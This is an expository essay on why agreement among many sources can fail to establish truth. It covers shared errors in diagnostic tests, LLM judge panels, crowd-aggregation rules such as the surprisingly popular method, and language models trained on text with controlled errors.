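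A blog post, also titled *Too good to be true*, objected that the paper contains no data on actual line-ups and that people were too quick to apply its mathematics to them. This is a fair objection to the exact figures, because the 1% is an assumption (Gunn and colleagues suspected that it was too low). One commenter doubted that line-ups ever have enough witnesses for the effect to matter. That objection applies more to the steep fall at ten or thirteen witnesses than to the 94% peak, which is reached with only three.

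Gunn and colleagues also linked their result to a Talmudic rule that acquitted a defendant whom all the judges condemned. But the passage they quote gives a different reason for the rule, which is that the court must wait a day in the hope of finding new points for the defence.

Unanimity weakens a case only if a shared failure makes sources agree more reliably than honest sources agree on a true claim. In the identity parades, witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time when the parade is biased, but recognise a guilty suspect only 52% of the time when it is fair. If they recognised a guilty suspect 95% of the time, a long unanimous run would be evidence against bias, and the probability of guilt would keep rising.

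Computer tests for prime numbers are an extreme case, because a true prime passes every time. One standard test lets a non-prime through at most one time in four, so 64 independent rounds should reduce the chance of accepting one to 2^−128. But Gunn and colleagues estimated a chance of about 2.6 in ten trillion that, over a month, a memory error alters the program so that it accepts non-primes in every round. Further rounds can't reduce the risk below that figure, which is more than 2^80 times the intended one. They eventually stop adding confidence, though they don't reduce it. The remedy is memory that corrects its own errors.

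When further agreement lowers the probability that a claim is true, the probability needn't end at 50%. Gunn and colleagues also imagined a laboratory testing Roman pots for a trace element found in British clay, when a few factories had added the element themselves. If 80% of those factories' pots were British, a long run of positive tests would leave the probability of British origin at 80%. If the test still worked on those pots, but less reliably, the probability would fall at first and then climb back towards 100% as positive tests accumulated.

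In Li and Hai's voting model, every further approval in a committee makes it more likely that the proposal is good if errors are equally correlated on good and bad proposals. If errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals, near-unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a divided vote. An overall ρ, averaged over true and false claims, would not show whether errors are more correlated on the false ones.

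## When can reports alone not settle what is true?

An observer who has only a committee's votes may never learn how strongly the members' errors are correlated on bad proposals, however many votes there are. The observer could estimate that correlation by also checking which past proposals turned out badly.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it under the stated assumptions. A coin's probability of heads is identifiable from its tosses, because the share of heads approaches that probability as the tosses accumulate. The individual weights of two parcels are not identifiable from readings of their combined weight, since 3 kg and 5 kg add up to the same total as 4 kg and 4 kg.

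Reports alone cannot settle whether a claim is true if they would be the same either way. Suppose everyone says that the emperor is a giant. He may be a giant whose subjects judge height well, or a man of ordinary height whose subjects believe an old song that calls him a giant. If both possibilities predict exactly the same reports, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, so the reports leave the odds unchanged, and reports from another billion subjects would too.

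The reports are still evidence against other possibilities, such as that the emperor is of ordinary height and his subjects know it. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and every source would affirm it if it were true. If it is false, there is a 10% chance that a shared error makes them all affirm it anyway. Without a shared error, each source independently affirms the false claim 20% of the time. One affirming report then raises the odds that the claim is true from 1:1 to 3.6:1, and three raise them to 9.3:1, but more reports can never raise them above 10:1. Near that limit, the only likely alternative to the claim being true is a shared error, and the odds between those two are the same as they were before any reports.

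Many real errors leave traces in the reports, such as a copied misprint or a suspiciously uniform run of results, and then the likelihood ratio is no longer 1. Contradictions between sources can also reveal limits on their accuracy, even without any checked answers. A sincere error that everyone shares may leave neither clue.

### Swapping true and false

Any set of reports on yes-or-no claims fits two opposite accounts of what is true equally well. Let a source's reliability r be the probability that it reports correctly, whether the claim is true or false. Suppose we reverse the truth of every claim and replace every r by 1 − r. A source that is right 90% of the time affirms a true claim with probability 0.9. After the reversal, the claim is false and the source is right only 10% of the time, so it affirms the claim with probability 1 − 0.1, which is also 0.9. The same holds for every source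 and claim, so the reversal doesn't change the probability of any set of reports. Medical tests have the same ambiguity. According to *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests*, the results alone can't distinguish tests that are generally good from tests that are "catastrophically poor".

Analysts usually exclude the reversed world by assuming that most sources do better than chance, but this only lets them choose between two mirror-image solutions. To estimate the sources' reliabilities, they also assume that errors are independent given the truth. Under that assumption, any agreement beyond chance comes from the sources responding to the truth, so analysts can use the pattern of agreement to estimate how accurate each source is.

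A shared error can be consistent with the first assumption but violate the second. Suppose people are right 90% of the time on every subject, and their errors are independent. In a second world, the truth of every claim about the emperor is reversed, and a common misconception makes each person wrong about those claims 90% of the time. People give the same reports in both worlds. If one claim in ten is about the emperor, people in the second world do worse than chance only on that subject and are still right 82% of the time overall, so assuming that sources generally do better than chance doesn't rule that world out.

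Assuming that errors are independent would exclude that world, because the misled people's errors have a correlation of 0.39. But the reports give no reason to assume independence, since they are equally probable whether or not it holds.

### Medical tests without a gold standard

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades because many diseases have no gold standard, meaning a test accurate enough to treat as the truth. They want to use imperfect tests alone to estimate each test's sensitivity (the share of sick people who test positive), its specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative) and the disease's prevalence (the share of people who are sick). A test result is not testimony, but the same mathematics applies to people who answer yes or no.

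With two tests, each patient has one of four results: positive on both, negative on both, positive on only the first, or positive on only the second. Because the total number of patients is fixed, only three of the four counts are independent. But there are five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the prevalence. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, proposed adding a second population with a different prevalence. If the tests' error rates are the same in both populations, the second population adds three independent counts and only one unknown, its prevalence, which gives six independent counts for six unknowns.

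The design provides six numbers for six unknowns, so it is just identified, meaning that the researcher has exactly enough data to solve for every unknown, apart from a choice between two mirror-image solutions. Hui and Walter made that choice by assuming that the established test is better than chance. But no data are left to check whether the two tests' errors are independent. Allowing for dependence adds two unknowns, one for the errors the tests share among sick people and one for those they share among healthy people. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) gives the corresponding counts for more tests.

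| Design | Unknowns | Independent numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one population | 5 | 3 |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Two tests, two populations, with dependence | 8 | 6 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four tests, one population | 9 | 15 |

Hui and Walter applied their method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. Their two populations were 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people from a study at a Missouri sanatorium. Assuming the tests' errors were independent, they estimated that each test missed about 3% of cases.

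Rival explanations can predict exactly the same counts. In one, a fifth of people with tuberculosis react to the skin tests no more than healthy people do, perhaps because they are too ill. In another, 2% of healthy people react as if they had the disease, perhaps because they have been exposed to a related bacterium.

| | Independent errors | A fifth of the sick react like the healthy | 2% of the healthy react like the sick |
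|---|---|---|---|
| Cases missed, Mantoux | 3% | 23% | 3% |
| Cases missed, Tine | 3% | 22% | 3% |
| False alarms, Mantoux | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| False alarms, Tine | 1.6% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| Prevalence, school district | 2.7% | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| Prevalence, sanatorium | 72% | 90% | 71% |

Testing a million more people with the same two tests could not show which column is right. But the sanatorium study also included 362 patients in whom doctors had confirmed tuberculosis by growing the bacteria in the laboratory. One test missed 3.0% of them and the other missed 3.3%. These rates fit Hui and Walter's estimates and rule out the middle column. They don't rule out the last column, because all 362 patients had tuberculosis, and false alarms occur only in people without it.

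Hui and Walter thought independence reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. The two tests in their own example don't meet that standard, since both look for a reaction in the skin. Even quite different tests can share errors. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, used earlier data to measure the dependence between stool examinations and antibody tests for a parasitic worm. On a scale where 1 means identical errors, the dependence was 0.18 for infected people and 0.17 for uninfected people. For two tests for toxoplasmosis in pigs, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.49.

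Researchers have to choose among many models that allow for dependence. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that the wrong choice can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, and that with only a few tests, the wrong model may fit the data as well as the right one. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of methods for diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that it is typically very difficult to tell two common forms of dependence apart with ten or fewer tests. However, according to NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, Albert and Dodd later found that gold-standard results for even a small percentage of patients made the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence.

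Four tests provide six more numbers than a model that assumes independence has to estimate, so in principle a researcher can test that assumption. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated about half a million data sets with four tests, two of which shared errors among sick people. The usual checks identified the dependent pair only 10–12% of the time and wrongly pointed to the other two tests 50–65% of the time. A model that assumes independence treats the extra agreement between the dependent tests as a sign of accuracy, so it tends to overestimate their sensitivity and underestimate the specificity of the independent tests.

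The same thing can happen to people. Walter and Irwig describe three experienced readers who examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 men working in asbestos mines and mills. If their errors were independent, one reader missed an estimated 36% of abnormal cases, and the other two missed 24% and 25%. The first reader also seemed to raise about three times as many false alarms. This reader could have been the least skilled, but Walter and Irwig point out that the results are also consistent with correlated errors by the other two. Clinicians with similar training are likely to misclassify the same patients, which can make a colleague who doesn't share their errors look worse than they do.

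### Two people with the same evidence

When reports can't settle a question, people who start with different opinions may never agree. In the standard theory of learning, two people who reason by Bayes' rule and see the same informative evidence eventually agree, as long as neither gives the truth a probability of zero. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) showed that agreement can fail if the two are even slightly unsure how the evidence relates to the truth.

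In their simplest example, with illustrative figures, Eva thinks a claim has a 1/3 chance of being true, and Felix thinks it has a 2/3 chance. Both read an endless series of reports that either affirm or deny it. Eva expects 75% of the reports to be correct, and Felix expects 76%, each give or take a quarter of a percentage point. Each also allows a 1 in 1,000 chance that the reports have nothing to do with the truth, in which case any percentage is equally likely.

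Suppose the share of affirming reports settles at 75%. Eva becomes almost certain that the claim is true. Felix expected 76%, and after enough reports chance can't explain the difference, so Felix concludes that the reports are uninformative and goes back to a probability of 2/3. If the share settles at 76%, Felix becomes almost certain and Eva goes back to 1/3. If it settles at a value neither expected, both go back to their starting probabilities. In every case, their probabilities end up at least about 1/3 apart.

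Making Eva and Felix more confident, or bringing their expectations closer together, need not close this gap. For any standard model in which people know how the evidence works, Acemoglu and colleagues proved that some arbitrarily small amount of uncertainty produces lasting disagreement. Eva and Felix are each almost sure beforehand that they will learn the truth and that the other will not. They come to agree on what share of future reports will affirm the claim, and disagree only about what that share means.

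Acemoglu and colleagues give a case in which Felix's reaction is sensible. Detecting radioactive residue at three sites in a country would be strong evidence of a secret weapons programme, but detecting it everywhere would suggest that the instrument was responding to something else.

Eva and Felix would agree if each were certain that a true claim and a false one could never produce the same percentage. But that certainty requires giving some possibilities, such as uninformative reports, a probability of exactly zero. Someone who does that will never question the assumption, however badly the evidence fits it. Eva and Felix would also very probably come close to agreeing if they had the same expectations about the reports, including the same small doubts, even though they began with different opinions about the claim.

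Otherwise, much depends on how unlikely they think large surprises are. Suppose Felix expects 80% of reports to affirm a true claim and 20% to affirm a false one, and the actual share is 70%, as Eva expected. That is 10 points from what Felix expected for a true claim and 50 points from what he expected for a false one, so it favours truth. If the probability of a surprise falls with the square of its size (a fat tail), the share favours truth by only 25 to 1, however precise Felix's expectations were. If the probability falls much faster, as in a normal distribution, the ratio grows without limit as his expectations become more precise, and Felix ends up agreeing with Eva. Fat tails are hard to avoid in practice because they arise when people are unsure of their own model.

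Acemoglu and colleagues also proved that if the uncertainty is small enough, the two people's beliefs can stay very close for a long time before they separate. It takes thousands of reports to tell 75% from 76%, and until then Eva and Felix interpret them in much the same way. The result therefore matters more for very large bodies of evidence than for a dispute over twenty reports.

### Judges with a common error

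AI developers often use several language models as judges to score another model's answers. Two judges' scores may rise and fall together because both respond to quality, or because both make the same error of favoring a certain style. Their covariance gives only the sum of the two effects. If it is 1.8, quality might contribute 1 and the shared error 0.8, or the reverse. Adding more judges would only make the estimate of 1.8 more precise.

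Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, works out what additional data would separate them. In this model each judge's score is the sum of the answer's quality, an error common to all the judges, and a private error. There are also reference scores from outside the panel, such as human ratings, which may contain some of the common error too. (Sunkavalli calls these anchors, although nobody need have established that they are correct.) With at least two judges and two sets of reference scores:

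variance of quality = (K × P − M₁ × M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂)

Here K is the covariance between two judges, P is the covariance between the two sets of reference scores, and M₁ and M₂ are the covariances between the judges and each set. If K is 1.8, P is 1.1, M₁ is 1.2 and M₂ is 1.4, the formula gives 0.3/0.3, or 1, which leaves 0.8 for the common error. Neither set of reference scores has to be free of the judges' error, which is an advantage over methods that trust one set completely. In Sunkavalli's simulations, when the trusted set was badly contaminated, such a method classified another contaminated set as clean.

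The formula requires only one common error, and the data can't confirm this. Suppose a further bias affects the judges and both sets of reference scores equally, adding 0.5 to every covariance. The formula then gives 1.5 instead of 1, so it counts the bias as quality. Human raters could have this effect if they share the judges' taste for confident writing.

Sunkavalli has not yet found a real panel that fits the model, which requires every pair of judges to have the same covariance, apart from chance. Ratings of 431 stories by three people and of 499 answers by six language models both failed this test. Sunkavalli applied the formula to the six models anyway, using artificial reference scores whose correlations with the common error were set at 0, 0.4 and 0.7. The estimates were 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. Coarse scales also cause a problem. If the judges and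 the reference scores all use a scale such as 1 to 5, no number of reference sets is enough to determine how contaminated each set is. For example, the same data can fit a correlation of 0.3 or 0.8.

### Preferring the simpler explanation

One reply is that the two worlds shouldn't start with equal odds. Agreement among competent sources needs no further explanation if the claim is true, but if it is false, something must have led them all to the same mistake, and that more complicated explanation deserves a lower prior probability. This is often right. Someone who has never been to Australia, for example, would be foolish to give even odds to a worldwide hoax about its existence.

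But then the preference for simplicity settles the question, rather than the reports. If that preference puts the odds at 10:1 in favour of truth over shared error, they will still be 10:1 after a billion more reports that are equally likely under both explanations. If those odds are right, about one in eleven such claims is false. More reports of this kind can't show which claims are false, or correct the odds if they are wrong.

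A falsehood can be as simple as the truth. One popular song explains a billion overestimates of the emperor's height about as simply as one very tall emperor does, and anyone planting a falsehood can choose a simple one. In the tuberculosis study, the simplest explanation is that the tests erred independently, which has the fewest unknowns and fits the counts perfectly. Laboratory cultures later supported this explanation for the sick. But it would have been just as simple, and fitted the counts just as well, even if a fifth of the sick had not reacted to the tests.

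Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, tried a formal version of this preference in simulations. Their model allowed for dependence between every pair of tests, but used priors that pulled each dependence towards zero unless the data supported it. The model worked reasonably well when the tests shared errors only among sick people, although the researchers had built that restriction into it. In a harder case, four of five tests shared errors among both the sick and the healthy. Only 78% of the runs then reached a stable answer, and most of the estimates were much more biased than those from a model with the dependent tests correctly specified, but less biased than estimates that assumed independence.

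## What can be recovered from reports when the majority is wrong?

Besides answering a question, a source can answer related ones, and people can also predict how others will answer. These extra reports are still testimony, but they sometimes reveal a mistake that counting votes would miss.

### The surprisingly popular rule

When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes because they know it as a large, historic city in that state, but the capital is Harrisburg. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that can still find the right answer. Each person answers yes or no and also predicts what percentage of people will answer yes. The rule then selects whichever answer is more popular than people predicted on average.

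People who have heard of Harrisburg answer "no", but they realise that most others haven't, so they expect a large majority for "yes". People who answer "yes" expect nearly everyone to agree with them. The actual share of "yes" answers is lower than these predictions, so "no" is the "surprisingly popular" answer.

The general argument compares two possible worlds. Suppose 60% of people would answer yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. Everyone knows these two percentages, but not which world they live in. A person who gives Philadelphia a probability c of being the capital will then predict

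share answering yes = c × 90% + (1 − c) × 60%

Nobody predicts that less than 60% will answer yes, and anyone who thinks Philadelphia might be the capital predicts more. If Philadelphia isn't the capital, 60% answer yes, which is below the average prediction, so the rule selects no. If it is, 90% answer yes, which is above the average prediction, so the rule selects yes. A majority vote gives yes in both cases.

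For example, suppose everyone starts with odds of 4:3 that Philadelphia is the capital, then gets a private clue and answers yes or no accordingly. By Bayes' rule, a clue pointing to yes raises the odds to 2:1, and a person with that clue predicts that 80% of people will answer yes. A clue pointing to no lowers the odds to 1:3, and a person with that clue predicts 67.5%. If Philadelphia is not the capital, 60% of people get a clue pointing to yes and 40% get one pointing to no. On average, people predict that 75% will answer yes, but only 60% do.

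Asking people how sure they are would not be enough. Prelec and colleagues constructed two questions on which two-thirds of people answer yes with a confidence of 2/3, and the rest answer no with a confidence of 5/6. The correct answer is no for one question (whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania) and yes for the other (whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina). Votes and confidences are identical, so no method that uses only those can get both questions right. But people's predictions of how others will answer differ. On average, they expect 81% to say yes about Philadelphia and 42% about Columbia.

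In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec explains that some evidence is widely known while other evidence is concentrated in small groups. A vote counts Philadelphia's fame once for every person who has heard of the city. The rule uses people's predictions to discount the part of the vote they already expected.

The general limit on what we can determine from reports still applies. The rule works only if people have a good idea of how the vote would go in each world, and we can't confirm from the reports that they do.

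### How well it works on people

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, trivia, photographs of skin lesions that dermatologists judged, and the prices of modern artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than majority vote. On state capitals it made 48% fewer, but those questions suited it unusually well, because each one named the most populous city in a state and asked whether it was the capital. On trivia it made 14% fewer. People mostly predicted a nearly even split on those questions, so the rule could rarely overturn the majority.

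In the art study, voting made a shared bias worse. Professionals know that expensive works are rare, so they tend to guess low when they see an unfamiliar work. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The rule effectively lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

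Forecasts are a harder test because nobody knows the answer yet. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, asked students to predict 216 American football games. The surprisingly popular rule was right 51.4% of the time and majority vote 53.9%. Among the students who scored highest on a football quiz, the rule was slightly ahead, at 60.2% against 59.0%, a difference of two and a half games. It also had a small lead among basketball fans and among politically knowledgeable people predicting elections, where it got 91 of 110 races right and majority vote got 87.5. These margins are too small to prove much, but they fit the theory, which needs an informed minority. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, had more success with a related method, which uses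 people's predictions of other people's forecasts to find the likely experts. It outperformed the existing approaches they tried on 500 yes-or-no problems.

### Ignorance and manipulation

The rule can't help if nobody has evidence that bears on the truth. If everyone has heard the song about the giant emperor and nobody has seen him, the vote would be the same whether or not he is a giant. People who understood this would predict the vote correctly, so neither answer would be surprisingly popular. Relatedly, Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the answer that best fits the available evidence may be wrong when that evidence is misleading.

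Poor predictions can also make the rule reject something that nearly everyone knows. Suppose 97% of people say that the Earth is round and 3% deny it, but people on average expect only 2% to deny it. The denial is then more popular than predicted, so the rule selects it. The mathematical guarantee excludes this case by assuming that people reason perfectly about how others will vote.

A coordinated group can exploit the predictions. In the Philadelphia example, 60 of the hundred people answer yes, and the average prediction is 75%. If a group that wants yes to win joins them, its members can all answer yes and predict that nobody will. Each member adds one yes vote and adds nothing to the total of the predictions, so 16 are enough to make yes surprisingly popular. Using the median prediction instead of the average would raise the number needed only to 24.

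The rule can be much easier to manipulate than a majority vote. In the world where Philadelphia really is the capital, 90 of the hundred honest people answer yes, and on average they predict that about 79% of people will answer yes. A group that answers no and predicts that everyone will answer yes needs only 12 members to reverse the rule's result, compared with 81 to win a majority vote.

Prelec had earlier devised a scoring system, Bayesian truth serum, that encourages honesty by rewarding people for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. In theory, honesty earns the best expected score as long as everyone else is honest too. Prelec and colleagues suggest using it to discourage respondents from submitting false predictions to help a favoured answer. But it only deters people who care about their score, and a court that wants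 everyone to believe the emperor is a giant would accept low scores for its officials.

### Polling language models

Researchers can ask language models the same question hundreds of times and have them predict one another's answers. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) did this with five open models from three families. They used 100 questions each on general facts, common sense and future events, plus 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. Each model answered each question 25 times, for up to 125 votes per question.

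None of the five methods tested for combining the models' answers consistently beat a single answer. The methods were majority vote, the most confident answer, votes weighted by stated confidence, votes weighted by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular rule. All five did no better than chance on the questions about events whose outcomes came after the models were trained.

The models predicted the vote well, but this didn't help them find the truth. The surprisingly popular rule works only when some respondents know the answer and also know that the others don't, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues rarely found that pattern. On the exam questions, the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time. Reversing the rule isn't a usable method, because it did no better than chance on the other sets of questions, and someone without the answers can't know which kind of question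 they are facing. The exam's compilers had also screened out questions that leading models answered correctly, so most models were likely to be wrong on those that remained.

With only 100 questions in a set, the study could easily miss a modest improvement. On the factual questions, one model was right 74% of the time with single answers and 80% with the majority answer from 25 attempts, but the 80% figure has a margin of error of about plus or minus eight points. The other four models gained little or nothing. All five date from 2025 or earlier, so the result may not hold for the much stronger models available now.

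Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also gave models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters, each followed by an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than chance would explain, with correlations of up to 0.35. So the models don't agree only because they have learned the same facts. But the experiment can't show how much of their agreement on real questions has the same cause, because a model may choose among meaningless options quite differently from how it answers a question about history.

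Liu found in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* that every version of Bayesian truth serum was about one percentage point less accurate than majority vote when four models judged 871 code-review items. The gap was statistically significant, and a smaller test on general-knowledge and science questions showed the same pattern. Liu points out that the models share much of their training data, that they don't act strategically in response to a score, and that their stated confidences aren't coherent probabilities.

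The predictions still helped in judging how much to trust an answer. Every version of Bayesian truth serum reduced calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, by 21–32% compared with majority vote. Liu therefore recommends it for estimating uncertainty, but not for choosing answers. The score may also be useful in training, where *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses it as a reward to discourage models from telling users what they want to hear.

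### What contradictions reveal

Contradictions can expose some shared errors without anyone checking the answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. In one pair, sixty-one is less than seventy-two in the first statement and greater in the second. A model that accepts both statements has accepted a false one, and if two models do this, they have accepted the same false statement. An observer can tell this without knowing which number is larger.

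Gorbett and colleagues call it false agreement when two models both accept the false statement in a pair. If the models accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each accept 20% of false statements and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false statement 4% of the time. A correlation (ρ) of 0.25 between their errors adds another 4%, raising false agreement to 8%. But this calculation requires knowing which statements are false.

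To get a figure without that knowledge, consider what a model does when it accepts the false statement. Either it accepts the true one as well, which is a contradiction, or it rejects the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. Two models can therefore reach false agreement in four ways:

false agreement = P(both contradict themselves) + P(only the first does, the second flips) + P(only the second does, the first flips) + P(both flip)

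An observer can count the first term directly, and the other three can't be negative. So the share of pairs on which both models accept both statements is a lower bound on false agreement. Gorbett and colleagues call this bound the consistency floor.

In their example, two models judge 100 pairs of statements, and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. In six of those 10, both also accept the true statement. The rate of false agreement is 10%, but the floor is 6% because the models' answers in the other four pairs look exactly like correct ones.

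The same data give a very poor upper bound. Suppose both models correctly accept only the true statement in each of the remaining 90 pairs. An observer without the answers can't rule out that they accepted only the false statement in each. As far as the observer can tell, false agreement could be anywhere from 6% to 100%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured the floor, the minimum amount of false agreement that contradictions alone can establish, for 15 open models on four sets of paired claims. When the models answered in text, the floor accounted for 71–98% of false agreement, depending on the set, partly because the models tended to say yes to almost anything, including both claims in a pair. After the researchers raised the threshold for counting an answer as a yes, the floor accounted for 30–78%. With the higher threshold, on three of the four sets, 8–37% of the claims that two typical models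 both accepted were false, but contradictions alone could establish only 2–11%.

They also read the models' internal activity with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on claims known to be true or false. In a broader comparison on five sets of claims, with the tendency to say yes removed, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims in their text answers and 9.1% with one type of probe. The probes did better only because each was more accurate; their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation but changed how often both accepted a false claim by less than one percentage point.

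The probes' uncertainty also helped identify false claims. About 10% of the claims that both probes classified as true were false, but the share was about 23% in the tenth of claims closest to the borderline between true and false. A reviewer could use this to decide what to check first. The method still depends on claims that have already been checked, because the probes were trained on them.

### Consistent errors

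Suppose both models accept that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and reject that it is smaller. They are wrong, but neither contradicts itself. If the truth of the two statements were swapped, the same answers would be correct. We therefore cannot determine the rate of shared flips from the answers alone, as in the mirror-image worlds where every truth is reversed.

Training a model to be consistent can make its errors harder to notice, because it removes contradictions without necessarily removing errors. Gorbett and colleagues trained their main probes on both statements in each pair, which encouraged consistent answers. On three of the sets, both probes flipped their answers between the paired statements in 23–73% of their false agreements, while both text answers flipped in at most 5%. If sources never contradict themselves, the minimum error rate that can be inferred from their contradictions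 is zero, however often they are wrong.

People who share a misconception usually answer consistently. Those who believe the song will say that the emperor is a giant and deny that he is of ordinary height. The floor catches careless answers better than sincere false beliefs, and court officials who have agreed on a story can easily avoid such a simple contradiction.

Questions that connect several claims might reveal more. Suppose the emperor's subjects also say that he wears his father's armour, that it fits him perfectly, and that his father was short. At least one of their claims must be false, though the contradiction doesn't show which. Gorbett and colleagues proved that answers alone can't establish more than the floor, but their proof treats each pair separately, so it doesn't rule out learning more from connected questions. But an observer would have to think to ask about the armour,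 and the court could change that story too.

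## Do language models trained on mixed text prefer the truth?

A language model's training text often contains both the right answer to a question and a popular wrong one. TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021, was an early test of which answer models repeat. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model at the time answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. That makes sense if the models were learning what people write, because a larger model learns popular falsehoods more thoroughly too.

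TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. Its questions and answers have been public for five years, so newer models may have seen them in training, and a high score could come from memory. Developers also give chatbots further training that rewards accurate answers, so a chatbot's score is weak evidence of what it learned from its original training text.

A cleaner test is to train models from scratch on text whose errors the researcher controls. Krestnikov (2026) did this with mathematics problems in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*.

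### Problems solved both ways

Krestnikov's program generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each appeared in the training text with two worked solutions, one correct and one incorrect. The errors were random in one version of the text, while in another every error in a given type of problem followed the same false rule. The models were tiny by current standards, with between 3.5 million and 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

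To measure which solution a model preferred, Krestnikov calculated

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …]

Here P is the probability the model gives to a solution after reading the problem. The sum covers every wrong solution the program could have written, about 12 per problem on average. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give half the probability to the correct solution and divide the other half among the wrong ones, so its share would be exactly 50% however many wrong solutions there were.

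The 86-million-parameter models modestly preferred the truth over random errors, with a share of 59.0%. A second set of problems from a different program gave 59.4%.

The models preferred neither the truth nor a consistent false rule at any size. The shares were between 43.5% and 48.8%, but the false rule's solutions were slightly shorter than the correct ones, and models give shorter strings more probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

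The usual test in this field is a pairwise comparison, which checks whether a model gives a higher probability to the correct solution or to a single wrong one. If a model gives 50% to the correct solution and 5% to each of ten wrong ones, it has no overall preference for the truth, because the wrong solutions also total 50%. Yet the correct solution wins every comparison by ten to one. On the 86-million-parameter models, the correct solution won 87.4% of pairwise comparisons. That is 37 points above chance, about four times the 9 points found by measuring the correct solution's share of the probability.

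Scattered errors still have a practical advantage, because the correct answer can be the most likely single answer even when a model has no preference for it. When the largest of these models wrote their own solutions to 500 problems, those trained on random errors got 53% right, and those trained on a false rule got 36% right.

When the errors follow one rule, the outcome depends heavily on how common they are. If 60% of the solutions in the training text followed the false rule, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. At 80%, they preferred it in 90%. (The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one wrong solution.)

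The results for smaller models are hard to interpret. Against random errors, their shares were well below 50%, and the smallest models' share was 18.6%. But very small models also assign probability to solutions that never appeared in training. Even after training on similar text with no errors, the smallest had a share of only 64%. On the second set of problems, models with 12 million parameters already showed a preference for the truth.

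### Errors with a learnable pattern

Krestnikov next trained larger models, with 418 million to 3.1 billion parameters, to test whether it matters that a model can predict the errors. In every version except the one with a single false rule, each problem had the same 17 or so possible wrong solutions, and the versions differed in how the program chose which of them to print.

| How the program chose the wrong solution | Share for the correct solution |
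|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a calculation that the models never learned | 53.2–56.1% |
| By one false rule for every problem of a type | 49.3–50.7% |
| From the last digits of two or three numbers in the problem | 47.6–49.2% |
| From the last digit of one number in the problem | 43.1–44.7% |

The easier the pattern was to learn, the smaller the correct solution's share. In the last row, the 474-million-parameter models still gave the correct solution the highest probability, roughly 43%, compared with 23% for the wrong one that the pattern selected and 34% for all the other wrong ones combined. Krestnikov's saved results can't show whether the pattern drew the models towards falsehood or only made them less sure of the truth.

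The paper's title refers to an explanation that Krestnikov has since partly withdrawn. The explanation starts from the fact that training a model to predict text is mathematically equivalent to training it to compress text. Correct solutions all follow from the rules of mathematics, but a model has to memorise each random error separately, so a model that compresses well should favour the truth. By the same reasoning, the more memory a false rule takes to store, the more strongly the model should favour the truth over it.

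Two experiments seemed to confirm this, but the apparent gains came from models that couldn't predict which error would appear and so spread their probability over several. When the errors came from two false rules instead of one, the correct solution's success in pairwise comparisons rose from 47% to 79%, but its full share, which counts all the possible wrong solutions, stayed at 48%. When a single false rule required the model to store 64 constants instead of one, the correct solution's share against the printed error rose from 56% to 72%, but its full share fell from 56% to 51%. Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that longer false rules are at a greater disadvantage, and keeps compression only as the idea that motivated the work.

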